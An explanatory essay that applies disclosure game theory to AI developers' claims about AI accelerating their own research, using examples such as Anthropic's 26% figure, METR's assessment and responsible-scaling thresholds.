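# AI Speedup Claims and Their Conflicting Audiences: Investors, Rivals, Regulators and Employees

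## What is an AI speedup claim, and who acts on it?

An AI speedup claim is a public or private statement by an AI developer about how much AI accelerates its own research or engineering. The claims that attract the most attention come from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level. People who work on AI policy follow these claims because AI that helps build better AI could speed up the whole field, perhaps beyond what human overseers can keep up with. Economists have a more general interest in how different readers respond to the same announcement from a firm, since some of those responses hurt the firm.

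Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. An investor deciding whether to buy Anthropic's shares may take this to mean more research for each dollar spent. A research manager at a rival lab may take it as evidence that handing whole tasks to AI agents works, and hand over more of her own. An official may worry that human checks are falling behind, and an engineer at Anthropic may wonder what her job will be in a year. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* names the public, third parties and governments as the intended readers, but investors and rivals can read it too.

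### What the word "speedup" covers

The 26% is a share of work, not a measure of speed. It is one of five quantities that companies and journalists tend to confuse with one another.

Code share is the percentage of a firm's new or merged code that AI wrote, where merged code is code added to the firm's shared codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a code share above 80% for May 2026. Code share only measures who wrote the code, so a firm could reach 100% without shipping anything sooner. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert code share into a speedup for engineers.

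Output per engineer is the amount one person produces in a day or a quarter. A firm can measure it by counting merged lines of code or by asking staff to estimate it. Anthropic did both, and got a multiple of 8 from the line count and about 4 from the staff estimates. Unnecessary code raises a line count as much as good code does, and Anthropic calls the 8 "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

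Time saved on a task compares the hours a person would need with the hours the task takes with AI. Claude took about two hours to trace a fault for one Anthropic engineer, work that would normally have taken two or three days. The ratio holds only for that task, and people tend to report the tasks that went well. People often also use "speedup" to mean how much faster a program runs. In a standing test, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run faster. By April 2026, the rewritten code ran about 52 times faster than the original. That figure measures the program's speed, not the researcher's, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup.

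The 26% is the share of research work that AI leads. Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The scale measures how people and AI divide the work, and a task that AI leads may take as long as it did before.

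The last kind of speedup claim is about the overall pace of progress, or how fast a firm's models improve compared with some earlier period. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that its pace in October 2026 was about 1.9 times that of March 2024 to October 2025, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The figure is fragile because it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other labs (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

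Overall pace reflects everything that changed between the two periods, including hiring and computing power. The research speedup measures only how many times faster research goes with AI help than without it. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI contributed 0.72, and without it the pace would have been 1.18 times the old one. The research speedup is then 1.9 divided by 1.18, or about 1.6. This estimate is still rough because researchers were already using some AI in the earlier period.

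These numbers differ so much mostly because speeding up one part of a job speeds up the whole job by less. Suppose a researcher spends half her week writing code and half on everything else, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. A week's work now takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a week, a speedup of about 1.8. Even if the coding took no time, the speedup would be only 2. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic reports encountering it, with human code review as the new bottleneck. Staff who feel much faster may be right about their own tasks, but their estimates are little evidence of the company's overall speedup. In informal polls that October, some Anthropic employees estimated their own gain at up to 12 times. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because individual gains do not add up to acceleration of a whole firm.

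Estimates differ on how much faster people must work before overall progress doubles in speed. Anthropic estimated that it would take an uplift roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this and guesses that a fivefold acceleration of researchers' labour would be enough. So readers who accept a figure of "4 times" may still disagree about whether progress has barely sped up or nearly doubled in speed.

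### Who can do what about it

An audience here is a group that reads a claim and then acts in a way that affects the firm. Five audiences matter most. Existing rivals and potential entrants need separate rows because rivals are already spending money to compete, while potential entrants have yet to decide whether to start. Good news might tempt them to enter the market, a risk economists call the entry threat.

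| Audience | What it can do after reading | The firm gains if | The firm loses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Buy or sell shares, fund the next round, ask for proof | They expect higher profits | They decide that rivals can get the same benefit cheaply |
| Existing rivals | Copy the method, move staff and computing power to it, retreat, agree to slow down | They give up ground, or slow down together with the firm | They catch up |
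| Potential entrants | Enter the market or the same line of research, or stay out | The lead looks too long to close | The method looks easy to copy |
| Regulators | Demand reports, require human involvement, set thresholds, do nothing | The rules hold rivals back more | The rules hold the firm back more |
| Employees and recruits | Join, stay, ask for more money, resign, warn the public | They want to work where research moves fastest | They fear for their jobs or for everyone's safety |

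Each audience in the table can respond to a claim in ways that help or hurt the firm that made it, and the effect is least obvious for regulators. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists decisions that policymakers may face as AI takes over research: what firms must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement, and where to set regulatory thresholds. (A threshold is a level of capability or acceleration at which a rule or a company policy requires action.) Any of these decisions could restrict the firm whose claim prompted it, but a rule can also bind the firm's competitors.

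The same speedup claim can hurt or help a firm under the same regulator, depending on whom the resulting rule covers. In an example with invented numbers, a firm announces a large speedup, and the government responds by requiring human review of experiments that AI runs. If the rule covers only that firm, it might lose 10 from slower research and another 5 from customers who move to rivals, a total of 15. If the rule covers everyone, and the firm already does most of the required review, it might lose 3 but gain 8 from the delay to its rivals, leaving it 5 ahead.

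Anthropic draws a similar distinction about slowing down. It expects that it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too, and argues that a pause by one lab alone would mostly change who is in front. A firm can sincerely fear a technology and still benefit when the law slows everybody, so this position does not show that a firm asks for regulation in order to hurt its rivals.

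Regulators may also refuse to act. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that days before the 26% figure appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for government regulation, and President Trump had dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. The same evidence can still have consequences under a company's own policies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

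### Statements that readers can check

How a reader should treat a claim depends on what would have stopped the firm from inventing it. A verifiable disclosure is a statement that a firm may withhold but must make truthfully, because readers can check it. Cheap talk is a costless, non-binding statement that nobody can check.

Imagine three firms, worth 30, 60 and 90. Investors cannot tell which is which, so they consider each value equally likely and pay what they expect a firm to be worth. If claims are free to make and a bigger boast would bring a higher price, all three firms will claim to be worth 90. Investors expect this, so they ignore the claims and pay the average, 60. This is an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing what they do, given what the others do. It is called a pooling equilibrium because firms with different facts say the same thing. In a separating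 equilibrium, their statements differ and reveal the facts. Claims that are free to make, known as cheap talk, can sometimes separate firms, but only where something other than the price gives the weaker ones a reason not to boast.

Most speedup claims lie between the two types. A firm can count the share of its code written by AI from its own records, but outsiders cannot see those records. Staff surveys are even harder to use. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a survey of model use gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of the sample size, the framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Even if a firm reports its survey honestly and an auditor confirms every response, readers learn only what the staff believed.

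### Why one audience gets the whole truth

In the next case, the three firms can make verifiable disclosures, but only to investors. Each firm can prove its value or stay silent, but it cannot lie.

Suppose all three firms stay silent. Investors pay 60 for any of them. The firm worth 90 can raise its price by 30 by proving its value, so it does. Investors now know that a silent firm is worth either 30 or 60, so they pay 45 for one. The firm worth 60 can then gain 15 by proving its value, so it does too. Only the firm worth 30 is left, so investors know its value whether or not it speaks, and they pay 30.

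The same thing happens with any number of firms. The market prices a silent firm at the average value of all the silent firms. The best of them is always worth more than that, so it discloses, which lowers the average for the rest. Economists call this the unraveling result. *Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2012) traces it to 1980 and 1981 papers by Grossman and Hart, Grossman, and Milgrom. If the result held for AI developers, no law would need to make them publish speedup figures, and publishing none would amount to announcing a poor one.

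It rests on conditions that Guttman and colleagues spell out: everyone knows that the firm has the information, disclosure costs nothing, and readers can verify what the firm discloses. The first condition fails if, for example, half of all firms have never measured their value and cannot prove that they haven't. Firms that know they are worth 90 or 60 still disclose it. But a silent firm is now three times as likely to be one that hasn't measured its value, worth 60 on average, as one that knows it is worth 30. Investors therefore value a silent firm at 52.5, so a firm that knows it is worth 30 gains by staying silent. AI research seems to fit this case, because acceleration is hard to measure and a developer can plausibly say that it has no reliable number.

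The cost of disclosure can also keep firms silent. If proving its value costs a firm 20, the firm worth 90 still discloses, because it keeps 70. The firm worth 60 would keep only 40, less than the 45 it gets by staying silent, so it does not disclose.

### What changes when a rival is listening

In all of these cases better news brings a higher price, so the best firm has the most to gain by speaking. A second audience can take away that gain. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) describes Wagenhofer's model, in which investors and an opponent, such as a competing firm, read the same truthful disclosure. Investors reward good news, but the opponent takes an action that costs the firm money only when it believes the firm's value has reached some threshold.

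Adding such a rival to the example of the three firms stops the unraveling before it starts. The rival enters if it believes a firm is worth 75 or more, and its entry costs that firm 40. If all three firms stay silent, investors pay 60 for each, and the rival stays out because it also expects a value of 60. If the firm worth 90 proves its value, the rival enters and leaves it with 50, which is less than the 60 it gets by staying silent. It therefore stays silent, and the firm worth 30, which would otherwise have been exposed, still sells at 60. The firm worth 60 gets 60 whether or not it speaks. If it does speak, the two silent firms still average 60 because they are worth 30 and 90.

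Full revelation is still possible in this model. If investors and the rival both expect every firm to disclose, they will assume a silent firm is the one worth 30, so the firm worth 90 will disclose because it prefers 50 to 30. But with a second audience, full revelation is no longer guaranteed, because the outcome depends on how readers interpret silence, and more than one interpretation can lead firms to behave in a way that confirms it. Suijs shows that adding even a small fixed cost of disclosure to the threat from the opponent rules out full revelation.

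Silence also becomes harder to interpret. In Wagenhofer's model, a firm may keep quiet because its news is bad, or because its news is good but not good enough to be worth the opponent's reaction. Anthropic gave the second kind of reason for its redactions to METR's assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to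 the public at the time. Investors could read that its development had roughly doubled in pace, but the evidence on what drove the change stayed largely hidden from them and from rivals. If investors were the only audience, they would have good reason to assume the worst about the redacted evidence, but because rivals can read the report too, investors cannot tell whether the redactions cover a weak case or a valuable method.

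## When does the threat of competition make a firm reveal or hide a speedup?

The rival in the last example kept the best firm silent, but a rival can also prompt a firm to disclose disappointing news to show that its market is not worth entering. Darrough and Stoughton (1990) modelled both effects in *Financial disclosure policy in an entry game* and found that a strong threat of entry can lead to more disclosure.

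### A developer, its investors and a possible entrant

In their model, an incumbent firm, one already in the market, needs to raise capital. It learns privately whether its prospects are favourable or unfavourable, and it can either prove this or stay silent. Investors price its shares, and a potential entrant decides whether to pay a fixed cost to enter the market, which is worthwhile only if the prospects are good enough. The incumbent wants investors to think its prospects are favourable and the entrant to think they are unfavourable, but both hear the same statement or silence.

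Suppose that AI has given a developer either a large or a small gain in research speed, and only the developer knows which. With invented numbers, its profits are:

| | Profit without entry | Profit with entry |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain | 100 | 60 |
| Small gain | 40 | 20 |

The owners sell 40% of the firm now and keep the rest, so their payoff is 0.4 times the share price plus 0.6 times the profit. The share price equals the profit investors expect, allowing for the rival's possible entry. Entering costs the rival 20. It then earns 30 if the developer's gain was large, since a large gain means the line of research is productive, and 10 if the gain was small. If the rival puts the chance of a large gain at p, it expects to earn 10 + 20p, so it enters when p is above 0.5.

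Suppose everyone initially believes there is a 70% chance of a large gain. If the developer stays silent whether its gain is large or small, the rival enters and investors pay 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48. The owners of a small-gain firm then get 0.4 × 48 + 0.6 × 20 = 31.2. They would get 40 by proving that their gain is small, because that would keep the rival out, so they disclose. Everyone can then infer from silence that the gain is large, so the large-gain firm gets 60 whether or not it speaks.

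This is unraveling in reverse: the firm with the worst news speaks first, and silence comes to mean good news.

If the starting estimate is 30% instead, both types of firm can do better by staying silent. The rival stays out, and investors pay 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58 for a silent firm. The large-gain firm gets 0.4 × 58 + 0.6 × 100 = 83.2 from silence, against 60 if it discloses and the rival comes in. The small-gain firm gets 0.4 × 58 + 0.6 × 40 = 47.2, against 40 if it discloses. The large-gain firm stays silent to keep the rival out, while the small-gain firm does so to keep investors from learning that its gain is small.

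Full disclosure is an equilibrium at 30% as well. If readers assume that a silent firm has made a large gain, a small-gain firm that stays silent will face entry and get 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 36. It would get 40 by disclosing, so it discloses, and the readers' assumption is right.

In another equilibrium, disclosure is partial. The small-gain firm discloses four times out of seven and the large-gain firm never does. A silent firm is then equally likely to be either type, so the rival is indifferent about entering, and it enters half the time. Investors pay 55 for a silent firm. The small-gain firm gets 40 whether or not it discloses, and the large-gain firm gets 70 by staying silent. Matsuno (2024), in *Disclosure, Signaling, and First-Mover (Dis)advantage*, notes that Darrough and Stoughton's model also has multiple equilibria. Again, which equilibrium occurs depends on how readers interpret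 silence.

### Why a stronger threat can produce more disclosure

The threat of competition grows as the cost of entry falls. In the next table, only the cost of entry changes, and the chance of a large gain stays at 30%.

| Cost of entry | What the rival does | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Above 30 | Stays out whatever it hears | The large-gain firm discloses, to raise its share price |
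| 16 to 30 | Stays out unless it has reason to think the gain is large | Both may stay silent, though partial and full disclosure are also possible |
| 10 to 16 | Enters unless it sees proof of a small gain | The small-gain firm discloses, to keep the rival out |
| Below 10 | Enters whatever it hears | The large-gain firm discloses, to raise its share price |

Both firms can stay silent only in the second row, where the rival is undecided and silence keeps it out. If the cost of entry falls from 20 to 14, the rival enters whenever it puts the chance of a large gain above 0.2, so silence no longer deters it. A small-gain firm that stayed silent alongside the large-gain firm would get only 24.8, so it discloses and gets 40. Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, explains the 1990 result the same way: the incumbent with unfavourable news has the strongest incentive to disclose,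 and when deterring entry matters enough, full disclosure is the only equilibrium.

A firm also has more reason to disclose when a rival's entry would hurt it less. Suppose the entry cost is again 20 and the chance of a large gain is 30%, but entry leaves the large-gain firm with 90 instead of 60. The firm now discloses, because silence would leave it with only 83.2. A developer that expects to stay well ahead even after others follow it therefore has good reason to publish.

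Owners who plan to sell shares may still prefer not to disclose. In the original example, where entry leaves the large-gain firm with 60, its owners would prefer disclosure to joint silence only if they were selling more than 95% of the firm. If entry leaves it with 90, selling 24% is enough.

Verrecchia, another accounting theorist, objected that an entry game "exaggerates the usefulness of 'bad news' to discourage market entrants", and Darrough accepts the point. The bad news also has to be provable. Darrough notes that a firm can back up good news with customer orders or technical specifications, but to prove bad news it may have to show that good conditions do not exist. A developer would find it hard to prove that AI has barely accelerated its research, since a rival could always suspect it of leaving out its best results. If the small-gain firm cannot prove that its gain is small, the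 reverse unraveling never starts, and rivals may enter who would have stayed out had they known the truth.

### When the entrant has private information too

Speedups vary in size, and a developer does not know how much it would cost a rival to follow. Feltham and Xie (1992), in *Voluntary financial disclosure in an entry game with continua of types*, extended Darrough and Stoughton's model so that the incumbent's news can fall anywhere on a continuous scale and the entrant may know its own cost of entry while the incumbent does not. They find that the same tension between investors and competitors leads managers to disclose only part of the time, and that managers may reveal or withhold both good and bad news because of it.

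A private entry cost also makes the partial-disclosure equilibrium more realistic. In the example above, the rival had to enter at random half the time, and it is hard to imagine a company deciding that way. Suppose instead that the rival's cost is equally likely to be 14 or 26, and only the rival knows which. If a silent developer is equally likely to have made a large or a small gain, the rival expects to earn 20 before paying its cost, so it enters if the cost is 14 and stays out if it is 26. The developer still faces a 50% chance of entry, so its payoffs are still 40 and 70.

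But when the chance of a large gain is 30%, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to stay silent. A low-cost rival would now enter anyway, and the small-gain firm would get 36 from staying silent but 40 from disclosing. So a developer that is unsure how easily others could follow it may have to publish a small gain it could otherwise have hidden.

### News about a method and news about a firm

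So far, a large gain has always attracted the rival. That makes sense if the gain comes from a method that anyone with enough computing power could copy, such as the cheap training techniques that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published. If the gain depends on something only one firm has, such as data that nobody else can collect, news of it may deter rivals.

*Voluntary Disclosure with a Potential Competitor* (Orhun, 2011) combines the two kinds of news. The incumbent knows whether market demand is high or low and whether its own costs are high or low. High demand attracts an entrant, and a low-cost incumbent discourages it. In AI research, high demand corresponds to a method that works for everyone, and low costs to an advantage that belongs to one firm. An entrant would most like to face a developer that has no advantage of its own and whose method works for everyone.

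Suppose the entrant would earn 30 in that case, 18 if the method works for everyone but the developer also has its own advantage, 12 if there is neither a copyable method nor an advantage, and 4 if there is only the advantage. If all four cases are equally likely and every developer stays silent, the entrant expects to earn 16. Developers in the 4 and 12 cases therefore disclose to make entry look less attractive. The remaining two cases average 24, so the developer in the 18 case discloses as well. Only a developer with a copyable method and no advantage of its own stays silent, so the entrant can infer its type from its silence. Orhun shows that this is the only equilibrium in pure strategies (those in which nobody chooses at random), and that it does not depend on how the firms compete after entry.

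That outcome is no longer the only possible one if the developer has to borrow money that it may be unable to repay. In this version of the model, the developer defaults if a rival enters, so lenders charge more when they expect it to be worth little after entry. A firm with no advantage and no copyable method can now gain by staying silent along with a firm whose method is easy to copy. The weaker firm gets cheaper debt, and the other faces a lower risk of entry. This works only if the profit after entry of the firm with the copyable method falls within a middle range. If that profit is too low, the weaker firm's debt does not become cheap enough to justify the added risk of entry. If it is too high, the firm with the copyable method would rather disclose, so that lenders set its rate by its own value.

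Readers may also fail to understand what a firm discloses. Orhun (2019), *Disclosure Decision in an Entry Game With Costly Information Interpretation*, models a case where readers must spend resources to interpret what a transparent firm publishes. Full revelation no longer occurs in that case, and some or all types of firm pool, meaning they make the same disclosure choice. Speedup claims seem to fit this case well, since even specialists cannot convert the share of code written by AI into a research speedup.

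A firm can deter a rival by announcing its firm-specific strength, even very crudely. *Bidder Disclosure and Entry Deterrence in Second-Price Auctions* (Botelho and Shalders, 2026) studies an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Before learning how much it values the item, the incumbent bidder commits to announcing only whether that value is above or below a cut-off. A rival then decides whether to pay to take part.

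Suppose the incumbent's and the rival's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Without an announcement, the rival expects to gain 1/6 from the auction before paying its entry cost. If the incumbent announces that its value is above a cut-off t, the rival's expected gain falls to (1 − t)²/6. With a cut-off of 0.5 and an entry cost of 1/24, the rival would exactly break even, and the model assumes that it then stays out. The announcement therefore deters a rival whose expected gain would otherwise have been four times its entry cost. The seller's expected revenue falls from about 0.33 to 0.10.

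Botelho and Shalders mention that the telephone company Pacific Bell reportedly discouraged competitors from bidding for the Los Angeles licence in a US spectrum auction by publicly announcing a "commitment to win". Their result depends on the incumbent committing in advance to report low values as well as high ones. A developer that publishes its speedup only in good quarters has made no such commitment, so rivals have less reason to be deterred.

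### Rivals that are already in the market

The companies most likely to react to a speedup claim already train frontier models, so for them entry means moving computing power and staff into automated research. Darrough's 1993 paper fits them better than an entry game does, because its two firms already compete.

In a simple example, two firms sell the same product at a price of 30 minus their total output, with no production costs. Each makes 10 units and earns 100. Firm A then finds a method that earns it 6 more per unit. If A keeps the method secret, its rival still makes 10 units, while A makes 13 and earns 169. If A announces the method and the rival can copy it, both make 12 units and A earns 144. If A announces it and the rival cannot copy it, the rival cuts back to 8 units, while A makes 14 and earns 196. Firm A should therefore announce the method only if its rival cannot copy it.

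The advice changes if firms compete by setting prices. Darrough compares both kinds of competition, using news about the demand that both firms face and news about one firm's own costs:

| | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Good news about shared demand | Hide it, or the rival will expand | Share it, and both can charge more |
| Good news about one's own costs | Share it, and the rival will cut back | Hide it, or the rival will lower its price |

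AI developers seem to compete on both quantity and price. Buying computing power is like choosing a quantity, while selling access to similar models is closer to competing on price. A developer with unusually low research costs might want its rivals to know this when they plan their data centres, but not when they set their prices. Investors like good news in all four cases, so the firm's incentives to impress investors and to influence its rival conflict only in the two cases marked "hide it".

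The effects also depend on how many rivals there are. If firm A has three rivals, announcing the copyable method costs it 36% of the profit it would make by keeping the method secret, compared with 15% if it has one rival. Announcing an advantage that nobody can copy raises its profit by 44% with three rivals, compared with 16% with one. Because frontier AI has few competitors, a developer may lose less by publishing a method than it would in a crowded market, but also gain less by announcing an advantage that rivals can't copy.

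Outside AI, research on existing rivals mostly suggests that competition encourages secrecy. Matsuno cites six empirical papers, published between 2010 and 2021, that find less disclosure where competition is stronger. In Matsuno's own model, a market leader cannot prove what it knows about demand, but it can publish a binding production plan. It does so only when demand is low, because a large plan would encourage its follower to produce more, and it publishes less often when the products are more similar. *Voluntary Disclosure Under Imperfect Competition* (Ackert, Church and Sankar, 2000) reports experiments testing a related theory, in which firms disclosed bad news and withheld good news.

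These findings can be reconciled with Darrough and Stoughton's. A potential entrant may stay out of the market when it sees bad news, which gives a weak firm a strong reason to disclose it. An existing competitor will stay whatever it learns, and can only compete slightly more or less aggressively.

### Does silence still hide anything?

A firm can hide good news by staying silent only if its rivals are unsure whether it has any news. Darrough calculates how often a firm discloses when it competes by setting quantities and has news about shared demand, the case in which it would most like to hide good news. If the rival is certain that the firm has news, the firm discloses practically every value, because the rival would suspect that silence hid good news. If the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the firm has news, a firm with news discloses it about 80% of the time. At a 10% chance,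 the rate falls to about 58%.

When firms compete on price, whether a firm discloses news about its own costs depends on how similar the products are. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, a firm discloses its news 99.8% of the time at 0.4, 75% at 0.8 and only about 5% at 0.99 if its rival knows it has some. If frontier models become nearly interchangeable and developers compete on price, staying silent about research costs could remain effective even when everybody knows the developer has news about them.

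The size of the speedup is probably harder to keep secret. Developers can see what AI does for their own research, and Anthropic's 26% figure and METR's estimate of its pace are already public. A rival that already develops AI owns the computing power and employs the staff, so its cost of entry is the other research it gives up. If it expects large gains from automation, that cost looks small, and it belongs in the bottom row of the entry table, where the rival enters whatever the firm discloses. In that case, publishing a speedup figure does the firm little harm with rivals and can still raise its share price.

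Revealing the method behind the figure can help rivals catch up faster, which was Anthropic's stated concern when it redacted METR's report. The headline figure may also do harm, because a larger one could persuade a rival to move more computing power.

There seems to be no documented case of a developer doing this because of another's speedup claim. The redactions show only what Anthropic expected its rivals to do. The closest evidence comes from the car industry. Matsuno cites a 1999 study by Doyle and Snyder, which found that US carmakers often announce their production plans and that when one announces an increase, its competitors increase production too.

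A similar reaction among AI developers would be hard to detect. Their models improve at around the same time, so they might all automate more research in the same month without reacting to each other. Internal documents showing that a developer dropped a settled plan after reading a rival's claim would be much better evidence than two announcements close together.

Developers might all be better off if each had to publish. In Darrough's model of firms that choose quantities, each firm would commit in advance to withholding what it knows about shared demand, whatever the other does. If their products differ enough (below about 0.83 on the similarity scale), the firms face a prisoner's dilemma in which both would earn more if both disclosed, and consumers would benefit too. A voluntary industry body would struggle to enforce an agreement to disclose, because each member would rather withhold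 its own news, but a regulator could punish firms that withheld theirs.

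## How does a regulator's threshold change what a firm discloses?

Regulators often publish the threshold at which they will act, while rivals rarely announce what would make them react. A published threshold gives a firm just below it a reason to prove where it stands, and a firm just above it a reason to keep quiet. The model in Wagenhofer's *Voluntary disclosure with a strategic opponent* (1990) fits such a firm if the opponent is a regulator instead of a rival. The example of three firms worth 30, 60 and 90 was a small version of this model. Letting the firm's value fall anywhere on a scale shows how much information a threshold can lead firms to withhold.

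### A threshold at 60

Suppose a developer's research speedup is worth x to its owners, and x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. Only the developer knows x, and it can prove x or stay silent. The regulator imposes a rule that costs the developer 50 if it estimates that x is at least 60. Investors pay what they expect the developer to be worth after any cost from the rule. A developer that proves a value of 59 therefore sells for 59, while one that proves 61 sells for 11.

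Full disclosure is one equilibrium, as it was for the three firms. Readers take silence to mean an x of 0, so even the firm at 60, which keeps 10, does better by disclosing. Full disclosure is still an equilibrium under a harsher rule. If the rule cost 70, the firm at exactly 60 would do worst, losing 10, and readers could assume that any silent firm was at 60. Under full disclosure some type of firm always does worst, and as long as readers assume a silent firm is that type, no firm gains by staying silent. Full disclosure is therefore always an equilibrium in Wagenhofer's model, as Suijs notes.

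Other equilibria can exist beside it. Suppose investors pay a price P for a silent firm, and P is below 60, so the regulator leaves silent firms alone. A firm below 60 speaks if x is above P. A firm at 60 or more speaks only if x − 50 is above P, because speaking brings the rule down on it. The silent firms are then those below P and those between 60 and P + 50. Investors are right to pay P if these firms are worth P on average, which requires

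P² − 60P + 550 = 0.

One solution is about 48.7, and it gives this pattern:

| Value of the speedup | What the firm does | What it gets | What it would get by doing the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 48.7 | Stays silent | 48.7 | 0 to 48.7 |
| 48.7 to 60 | Proves its value | 48.7 to 60 | 48.7 |
| 60 to 98.7 | Stays silent | 48.7 | 10 to 48.7 |
| 98.7 to 100 | Proves its value | 48.7 to 50 | 48.7 |

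In this equilibrium, 87% of firms stay silent. The regulator estimates each silent firm at 48.7, so it takes no action, although 44% of them are above its threshold of 60. It misses 97% of all firms above the threshold.

A reader can infer very little here about the size of the speedup from a firm's silence. The speedup could be anywhere on the scale except between 48.7 and 60 or at the very top. An investor who assumed silence meant a weak result would be wrong 44% of the time, and an official who assumed it meant a hidden breakthrough would be wrong 56% of the time.

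The other solution is about 11.3. In that equilibrium, only firms below 11.3 and firms between 60 and 61.3 stay silent, so the regulator misses hardly any firms. The same threshold and penalty can therefore lead to almost complete openness or secrecy, depending on what readers expect silence to mean.

The firms cannot all stay silent here. If they did, investors would pay 50, and any firm worth between 50 and 60 could get more by proving its value without provoking the regulator. All three firms in the earlier example could stay silent only because none had a value between the average and the threshold.

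Proving a speedup also costs something. If proof costs a firm 10, it becomes possible in Suijs's version of the model for every firm to stay silent, because a firm just under 60 would keep less than 50 after paying for the proof. If the rule costs much more, say 90, and proof still costs 10, there is an equilibrium in which only firms between 60 and 80 stay silent. The regulator acts against silent firms, so even a firm with hardly any speedup pays 10 to prove that it is below the threshold.

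### What the regulator can change

A larger penalty can, unexpectedly, reduce disclosure. For a penalty of C, the last term of the equation becomes (3,600 − C²)/2, and the equation has a solution only if C is at least 60 divided by the square root of 2, or about 42.4. With a smaller penalty, too few firms above the threshold want to hide. The price of a silent firm then falls, which leads the better silent firms to disclose, and this repeats until every firm has disclosed. With a penalty above about 50.6, every firm above 60 can hide, together with those below 49.4. So a regulator that raises the penalty from 40 to 55 could go from seeing every speedup above its threshold to seeing none.

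Moving the threshold also changes the outcome. The next table shows the largest group of firms that can stay silent together at each threshold, with the cost of the rule held at 50.

| Threshold | Firms that can stay silent | Share of firms above the threshold that hide |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | 0% |
| 55 | Below 49.7, and 55 to 99.7 | 99% |
| 60 | Below 48.7, and 60 to 98.7 | 97% |
| 70 | Below 40, and 70 to 90 | 67% |
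| 80 | None | 0% |

With a threshold of 40, every firm would stay silent if the regulator left silent firms alone, and their average value would be 50. That is above the threshold, so the regulator would act against silent firms, and those with little to hide would disclose to avoid the rule. With a threshold of 80, too few firms are above the threshold to keep up the price of silent firms. Firms disclose the least when the threshold is just above the value of an average firm.

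A regulator could also change how it treats silence. So far it has acted on its average estimate, which is an odd way to treat a serious danger. If it acted whenever a silent firm was more likely than not to be above 60, nothing would change, since the chance is 44% in the larger silent group and about 10.3% in the smaller one. If it acted at any chance above 10%, neither silent group would be stable, and full disclosure would be the only outcome left. But this rule would also apply to developers who stay silent because they have no reliable number.

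The hiding depends on the jump in the regulatory burden at 60. If the regulator instead imposed a burden of half a point for every point of speedup, a firm at 100 would still bear a burden of 50, but every extra point of speedup would leave a firm half a point better off. The best of the silent firms would then always gain by disclosing, and the usual unraveling would follow.

In the mid-1990s the accounting researchers King and Wallin ran experimental markets with investors and an opponent, and their results supported Wagenhofer's partial disclosure over full disclosure. They fixed the opponent's behaviour in advance, so it is quite a good stand-in for an official who has published a threshold, but a poor one for a competitor, which would adapt. Full disclosure also requires readers to assume the worst when a firm stays silent, and they may not. In a simpler laboratory game with 422 participants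 and no opponent, readers underestimated how bad the undisclosed news was.

### The thresholds that companies have written

In the model, a regulator sets the threshold and estimates the speedup, but for AI research the developers have so far done both. The most detailed published wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026). Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that is probably due to automation.

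Acceleration counts as dramatic when it meets three conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect that overall AI capabilities are improving at double both the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to research and the fastest rate it has seen under such conditions over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

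Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power in a year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase overall. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold increase. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily meet the threshold, because twice the input does not always produce twice the progress.

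The words "observe or expect" allowed Anthropic to meet the threshold based on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November 2026 determination that it had met the threshold rested on expected future models. A regulator that relied only on tests of released models might reach the opposite conclusion at the same time.

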